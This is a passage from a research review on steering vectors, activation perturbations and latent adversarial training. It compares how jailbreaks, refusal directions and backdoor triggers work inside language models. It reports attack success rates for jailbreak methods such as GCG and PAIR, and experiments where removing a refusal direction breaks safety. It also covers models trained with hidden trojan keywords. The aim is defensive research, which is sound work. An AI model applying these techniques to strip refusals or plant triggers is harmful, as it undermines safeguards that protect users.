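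The resulting vectors were moderately similar. In four models vulnerable to many jailbreaks, every pair had a positive cosine similarity, with means between 0.49 and 0.66. At those values, one vector's direction accounts for 24% to 44% of another's squared length. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for an ineffective jailbreak that translated the request into Italian, were much less similar to the others, so the similarity is not only due to a general tendency of activations to point the same way.

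Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector at every position while the models processed jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector, including on types of jailbreak the vector did not come from. Random vectors of the same length only reduced it to between 57% and 71%. Adding the jailbreak vectors also induced harmful replies much more effectively than adding random ones.

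One feature the jailbreaks share is a weaker signal of harmfulness. Ball and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless questions, and found that successful jailbreaks made the activations less similar to it in most of the models. The size of the reduction was not clearly related to the success rate. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them, average jailbreak success was 48.0% instead of 2.3% in Vicuna 13B. In MPT 7B it was 6.6% instead of 4.5%, so most of the effect of subtracting the vectors in that model must come from something other than the harmfulness direction.

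In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found less in common between attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activation at the final prompt position. On new attempts that used methods from the training data, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two. When they left one method out of training and tested on it, mean accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. Guessing would give 50%. They conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features.

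The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A shift that occurs in both successful and failed jailbreaks would appear in the first comparison but wouldn't help distinguish them in the second. Some of the low accuracies may also come from a badly placed threshold, since a jailbreak method left out of training can succeed much more or less often than the methods used in training.

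Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to choose perturbations at all positions in the middle layer. Averaged over five models, moving activations along a linear probe's direction raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 27.8%. Adjusting each activation by gradient descent until a small neural network classified it as a successful jailbreak raised compliance to 41.0%. The features these probes learned from text therefore influence behaviour, but a single fixed direction seems to capture only some of them. A test of resemblance should compare a perturbation with several types of jailbreak separately, because the average of those types may not closely resemble any of them.

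### Looking for text that matches a perturbation

The reverse approach is to start from a perturbed state and search for text that produces it. Mishra and colleagues tried this with two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model a malicious persona. They used ten prompts for each vector in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. None of their searches reproduced the steered activations.

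The main search tries every token in the vocabulary at each prompt position in turn. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token in all 60 cases with steered activations. When forced to accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the usual unsteered reply.

Failure at the first token is unsurprising, because so few states are reachable there and the steering vector was present at every position. The search also assumed a prompt of the same length, so it provides little evidence about whether a longer prompt could come close to a perturbed state at the final prompt position alone.

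A second experiment allowed longer prompts by placing up to 64 examples of compliance before the request. In Llama-3.2-1B, adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, even though the largest numbers of examples overcame refusals. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and prompting work in different ways. But distance alone can't establish this, because a long prefix changes many things unrelated to refusal. Suppose the steering vector has length 5, and the examples move the activation by 12 at a cosine of 0.5 to that vector. The activation moves 6 units in the steering direction, more than steering would move it, but ends up 10.4 units from the steered state, compared with 5 at the start. Measuring the movement along the steering direction would show whether the two attacks work differently or the prefix just adds unrelated changes.

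An automatic prompt optimiser also failed. In another test, Llama-3.2-1B copied a steered reply word for word from its prompt, but its activations at those tokens still didn't match the steered ones, so identical output is poor evidence of similar internal states.

Mishra and colleagues also optimised up to 15 free vectors at the start of the input, but even these did not reproduce the steered replies. The search was probably too weak, since Tarasov and colleagues could make a model of the same size reproduce about 400 tokens exactly with one free vector. These methods did not find matching text, but the experiments don't give a reliable estimate of how often approximately matching text exists.

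### Which sites and positions are most like text

None of these studies compares sites or positions by how closely optimised perturbations resemble the effects of text. The ranking below is therefore inferred from the model's structure and from experiments with steering vectors and real prompts.

The final prompt position is probably the most text-like place for a perturbation, because its activations can depend on the whole prompt. This is largely true of the other template tokens after the user's message. Activations at early user tokens can take fewer values because they depend on less text, and those at template tokens before the message can take only one. At the embedding layer, the final template token always has the same vector. It can reflect the user's text only after attention has brought information in, so a text-like perturbation there belongs in a middle or late layer. The jailbreak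 studies found informative changes near the end of the prompt, but their main measurements were at those positions, so they don't show that other positions matter less.

Text in the prompt changes the activations at generated positions, so perturbing those activations can be realistic. The prompt's effect passes through attention, and its strength varies from token to token. Perturbing activations at the prompt positions and letting the model compute the rest should therefore resemble the effect of real text more closely than adding a constant vector at every generated token.

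Perturbing the residual stream resembles the effect of real text more closely than editing keys and values separately, which breaks the normal relation between the stream and the cache. The resemblance is still incomplete, because a perturbation to the stream in layer 15 leaves the cached entries of lower layers unchanged, while different text would change those too. Later tokens then attend to a cache that matches the original prompt in its lower layers and no prompt in its upper ones. Perturbing the attention output or the MLP output has no advantage when adding a vector there is equivalent to adding it to the stream.

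Whether positions share a norm budget may matter as much as the injection site. With a separate budget for each position, perturbations tend to be equally large everywhere, while with a shared budget they tend to be larger where the gradient is larger. A shared budget is closer to the uneven pattern that Heyman and Vandeputte measured, although the positions with the largest gradients are not necessarily the ones that real text changes most.

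## Transfer to other prompts, other models and text attacks

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three results. A perturbation found on one prompt may also work on other prompts. A direction found in one model may also work in another. And a model trained to resist perturbations of its activations may also resist text attacks. Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence for the others, because each depends on the site and positions in a different way.

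### Other prompts

Suppose a researcher optimises a perturbation for a 12-token prompt, with a separate vector at each position. To use it on a 9-token prompt, the researcher has to drop three vectors and decide how to align the rest. Aligning from the end keeps the vectors for the closing template tokens in place, because those tokens are the same in every prompt, but the vectors for the user's words are added to different words. The researcher optimised each vector using the gradient at one token in one context, so there is little reason to expect it to work in another.

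A single vector avoids this problem. A researcher can add it at the final prompt position, which every prompt has, or at all positions, however many there are. To optimise such a vector for reuse, the search minimises the total loss over a set of prompts xₚ, each with its own target ỹₚ:

minimise Σₚ L(g(f(xₚ) + δ), ỹₚ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Sharing δ between prompts reduces the number of tokens it can force in each one. By Fort's scaling law, a position that can force 128 tokens in one context could force only about 13 in each of ten contexts.

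There is very little evidence on how well optimised perturbations transfer between prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues left perturbations shared between prompts to future work, though they speculate that these would be easier to interpret and might better target the mechanisms behind bad behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues optimised vectors to work for many requests, but only as extra input vectors after the prompt, so their results don't compare injection sites.

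Steering vectors provide more evidence because researchers build them for reuse. Bao and colleagues' comparison of the first and last prompt tokens used vectors shared by many prompts. In their work on injection sites, Bosco and Srinivasan tested one set of refusal directions on several kinds of jailbreak. In Falcon-Mamba, adding these directions at the sublayer output cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate the start of the reply, from 87.0% to 16.5% for prompts that present the request as fiction, and from 81.5% to 30.0% for prompts that assign the model a persona. It also cut the rate from 93.5% to 5.5% on a different collection of harmful requests. In Mistral, the same method did not help against persona prompts.

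In the hybrid model Zamba2, steering at the attention output cut attack success from 31.7% to 0.0%, and steering at the output of the recurrent Mamba layers cut it to 5.0%. A direction was therefore reusable at either site, although Bosco and Srinivasan estimated a separate one for each.

A steering vector that works on every prompt also affects prompts where its effect is unwanted. With a classifier deciding when to steer, Falcon-Mamba refused 12.0% of harmless prompts that only sound harmful, the same as without steering. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed the classifier and steered on every prompt, the model refused 86.0% of them.

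A harder test of reuse is whether a vector works against attacks that weren't used to find it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building a vector that makes models resist jailbreaks. The plain method subtracts the mean activation on jailbreak prompts from the mean on the same requests without a jailbreak. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from the tens of thousands it has learned. This method compares the tokens of each request with and without a jailbreak template around them, keeps the features that shift consistently, and averages the shifts. The autoencoder's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so for any fixed setting this method also amounts to adding one vector at each token.

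Assogba and colleagues added both vectors to the residual stream at the same middle layer. They built the vectors from five jailbreak templates and tested them against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. The table gives safety scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. For each method, it shows the safest setting that lowered knowledge, instruction following and fluency scores by no more than 25 points each.

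| Model | No steering | Plain vector | Vector from selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

The vector from selected features carried over to the new attack much better in every model. Tuning may explain part of this advantage, because that method has two settings to adjust and the plain method has one. The two methods may also have steered at different positions, since Assogba and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as those that mark turns, when steering with features but don't mention doing so for the plain method. An ablation on Llama suggests that the direction mattered most. When they dropped both the token matching and the statistical selection but still steered through the autoencoder, the model became safe only by losing most of its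 usefulness.

### Other models

Copying a vector from one model into another usually fails, even if both models use vectors of the same length, because each model learns its own internal coordinates. The seventh entry of an activation in one model has no connection with the seventh entry in another. If the two sets of coordinates were unrelated, a copied vector with 4,096 entries would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, in absolute value, with the vector it was meant to match. Bosco and Srinivasan cite Shnaidman and colleagues for the finding that a direction copied this way does not transfer.

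They therefore fitted a rotation between the two activation spaces:

1. Run the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models, and record the activation aᵢ in the source model and bᵢ in the target model for each prompt.
2. Find the matrix R that minimises Σᵢ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I. This constraint preserves all lengths and angles.
3. Take the refusal direction u from the source model and use Ru in the target model.

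To test the result, they removed Ru from the target's activations on harmful requests, which should raise attack success if Ru controls refusal in the target. As a control, they mapped a random direction the same way, subtracted its component along the target's own refusal direction, and removed the remainder from the activations. The table shows attack success rates.

| Target and site | Source | No removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
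|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, sublayer output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, sublayer output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing Llama's direction worked as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is weaker, because removing a random direction also broke refusal on about a third of the prompts.

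The large gap between the two sites in Zamba2 probably comes more from removing the directions than from transferring them. Removing a direction from one sublayer's output leaves in place whatever the other sublayers wrote along that direction. Zamba2 has Mamba layers throughout but uses attention only every few layers, so an edit to the attention outputs may leave most of the refusal signal in the residual stream. Adding a vector doesn't have this limitation, and both sites worked well when Bosco and Srinivasan added Zamba2's own refusal directions.

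Transfer also depended on the site where they estimated the direction. A direction from Falcon-Mamba's sublayer output still controlled refusal after transfer, but one from a transformer's residual stream did not. This agrees with their matched-magnitude experiment, where the source of the direction had a much larger effect than the injection site.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a linear map without the rotation constraint, in both directions between three pairs of models. Removing the transferred direction raised attack success to between 25.5% and 79.0%, compared with 41.5% to 51.5% for the target's own direction. The random controls stayed within 5.5 percentage points of the success rate without removal. An unconstrained map can construct the target's refusal direction from the training pairs even if the source model has nothing equivalent, so Bosco and Srinivasan base their claim of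 a shared representation on the rotation.

But a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and the prompts used to fit it differ mainly in whether they are harmful. Successfully moving one direction is therefore not strong evidence that the two models represent refusal in the same way. Tests on new material are more convincing. Bosco and Srinivasan moved a harmfulness classifier from Llama to Falcon-Mamba and tested it on categories of harm left out of the fit. Its AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) averaged 0.95, the same as for Falcon-Mamba's own classifier. On the hardest category, the two classifiers scored 0.75 and 0.78. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompt pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.33, below chance (0.5).

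Fitting the map requires the target model's activations, and anyone who has those can usually estimate a direction there without transfer. Transfer is most useful when labelled prompts for the target are scarce. When both methods used the same few labels and false alarms were held at 5%, a transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts from a category missing from both methods' training data, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from scratch. The transferred direction had no advantage on kinds of harm that were in the training data. These figures measure detection, so they don't show that a transferred direction would also steer better.

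#### Perturbations found on a smaller copy

None of this involved moving an optimised perturbation between separately trained models. The closest experiment is the search by He and colleagues on a pruned copy of the model, which needed no map between the two models because the copy keeps the original's coordinates.

They measured transfer indirectly, by training the full model against the perturbations and then attacking it with GCG, a text attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Before training, GCG succeeded on 97% of examples against a version of Pythia-1.4B that classifies film reviews. The table shows its success rate after training.

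| Neurons removed from the copy | Attack success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

The choice of neurons mattered as much as the number. He et al. kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, summed over a sample of the training data. Removing a random 25% instead left attack success at 95%. They also proved a bound on how much progress the search loses by using the pruned copy, which grows with the total of this product over the removed neurons. Moderate pruning helped on a spam classifier, where attack success was 8% after training with the pruned copy and 26% after training with the full model. A perturbation may therefore transfer poorly between two networks with different gradients, even if their coordinates are identical.

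#### Methods that work on many models

Gu and colleagues say their random-noise attack generalises strongly across the 12 models they tested it on. In eight of these models, the noise succeeded in at least one layer on 52% to 98% of requests, depending on the model. But they scaled the noise to each model's activations and, for the stronger version of the attack, computed the gradients separately in each model. The results therefore show that the method works on many models, but not that a perturbation found in one model works in another.

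The choice of layer did not transfer reliably either. The most vulnerable layer was layer 25 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 17 in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Since the noise is random, part of this difference may be due to chance.

### Text attacks: the first results

Latent adversarial training is useful against ordinary attackers only if resistance to perturbations carries over to text attacks. The two main studies from 2024 found some evidence that it does, but they tested models that are now old.

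Casper and colleagues tested text attacks only on a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. They trained one version against latent perturbations in layer 3 of 24 and another against perturbations of the embeddings, then tested both on misleading passages written by people. The latent version improved the overall trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by 1.1% more than the embedding version did. This advantage is small, and the latent version also benefited from a search for the best layer.

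Their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat tested whether training could remove unwanted behaviour without examples of what triggers it. They first taught the model a mixture of good and bad text, along with eight trojans, each of which made a particular keyword produce a nonsensical string. They then trained it on good text alone while perturbing either the embeddings or the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. The better choice depended on the dataset:

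| Dataset | Forgetting bad text | Removing trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | No clear difference | Layer 4 better |
| BeaverTails | Layer 4 better | Embeddings better |

The trojans were the same in both experiments, so the remaining training data must have affected which method removed them better. Training on clean text strengthened the trojans in some runs with each kind of perturbation (random, in the embeddings, and in layer 4). The embeddings are the start of the residual stream, so this comparison is more about depth than the kind of site. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

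Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests while perturbing the residual stream at the prompt positions in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They also trained the same model against perturbations of its embeddings. The table compares this model with the original and with one that had refusal training but no perturbations.

| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
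| **Attack success** | | | |
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| **Ordinary performance** | | | |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation (0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
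| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR. Adding perturbations cut the remaining success rates by half or more and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points compared with refusal training alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the four layers from that of perturbing the embeddings, because it has no version of Llama 3 trained with embedding perturbations alone. Sheshadri and colleagues included such a version for Llama 2, and adding the latent perturbations gave the best average robustness.

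They also report that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, though this also made the total perturbation larger.

The method also helped against hidden text triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful replies after a secret keyword, and retrained them without using the keyword. They scored the replies with a model that rates harmlessness, where higher is better. For one keyword, replies to prompts containing it scored −6.95 before retraining, −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and 2.78 after preference training with latent perturbations. Adding the perturbations lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

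Results were less complete for removing knowledge about dangerous biology and hacking. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models for up to 20 steps on two relevant examples. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 59.9% in models trained with them. Training against perturbations made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it remained.

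### Text attacks: later tests

Assogba and colleagues repeated latent adversarial training on four newer models. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 in each, with the same absolute budget, and tested the models on 4,848 prompts made with 12 jailbreak methods. The table shows scores before and after training, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency | Knowledge |
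|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Protection carried over to text attacks in all four models, but the damage to their other abilities varied greatly. Qwen lost little, while Llama 3.1 almost stopped following instructions. The fluency score measures how well the models write in response to harmful requests, so Llama 3.1's near-perfect safety score is probably partly due to incoherent replies, which are rarely harmful.

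These losses are much larger than those Sheshadri and colleagues reported for Llama 3. One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on ordinary conversations, or penalised changes in the model's behaviour on them, to preserve its abilities, while the training objective that Assogba and colleagues give has no such term. A fixed absolute budget may also be mild in one model and severe in another, because the length of the activations varies between models. The earlier tests also did not include the instruction-following benchmark on which the losses were largest. The retest therefore shows that the method can severely reduce a model's abilities without careful tuning, but not that such losses are unavoidable.

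Resistance to text does not imply resistance to stronger perturbations, as Chen and colleagues' all-position attack showed.

#### Training at vulnerable layers

Gu and colleagues trained models to resist their random-noise attack. They collected 4,862 cases in which noise in one layer had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. For each training case, they added noise at the layer where the attack had worked and trained the model to give its original safe reply. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of ordinary ability.

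The attack's success rate in its best layer fell from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 36% to 13% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models' scores fell by 1 to 4 percentage points on a school mathematics test and by up to 4 on a common sense test.

Attack success rates fell throughout the network, and the most vulnerable layer changed, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen. Gu and colleagues conclude that training at chosen layers protects the whole model, but that the weak point moves. The training cases came from many layers, so it is hard to tell how far the protection spread beyond the layers perturbed in training. The researchers also retested the models only with noise in the activations, so the experiment provides no evidence about protection against text attacks.

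In a separate experiment, they combined the noise with GCG suffixes on models that had not had this training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success in at least one layer was 14% with GCG alone, 92% with noise alone and 93% with both. In four of the six models tested, the combination did worse than noise alone. There is therefore little sign that the text attack added anything, although they conclude that the two attacks reinforce each other.

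#### Perturbing the end of the input

The clearest recent comparison of depths is by He and colleagues, who trained film-review classifiers in several ways and attacked them by appending ten tokens chosen with GCG to each review. The table shows attack success on 100 examples.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Adversarial text | 58% | 35% | 19% |
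| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed activations in one later layer | 2% | 10% | 14% |

Training against perturbations in a later layer gave the best protection in all three models, but several differences favoured it. He and colleagues updated all the weights when they perturbed a later layer, but only small adapters when they perturbed the embeddings. They also searched over layers and budgets and reported the best combination. They perturbed only the last 20 tokens, which include the place where the attack adds its text. With 100 examples, the gap between 14% and 19% in Pythia could easily be chance.

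The advantage disappeared on a password-matching task with short inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded on 92% of examples without a defence, 88% after latent adversarial training, and 4% after training on adversarial text. The inputs were 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changed them substantially. He and colleagues suggest that training in activation space transfers poorly to text attacks about as long as the prompt. This would be expected of training that limits the norm of its perturbations.

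#### Whether anyone varied the site or the positions alone

None of these later tests compared the residual stream with attention outputs, MLP outputs, or keys and values while keeping everything else the same. Casper and colleagues tried queries, keys and values in 2024, but reported only that the residual stream worked best. Neither Assogba and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested how the choice of positions during training affects protection.

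He and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of token position. Instead of retraining all of Pythia-1.4B, they trained a small correction to the activations in one layer and varied how many tokens at the end of the input it covered. Extending this window from 1 token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the window also determined which positions they perturbed during training, so the improvement could come from perturbing more positions in training, correcting more positions at test time, or both. Varying the perturbed and corrected positions separately would distinguish these explanations.
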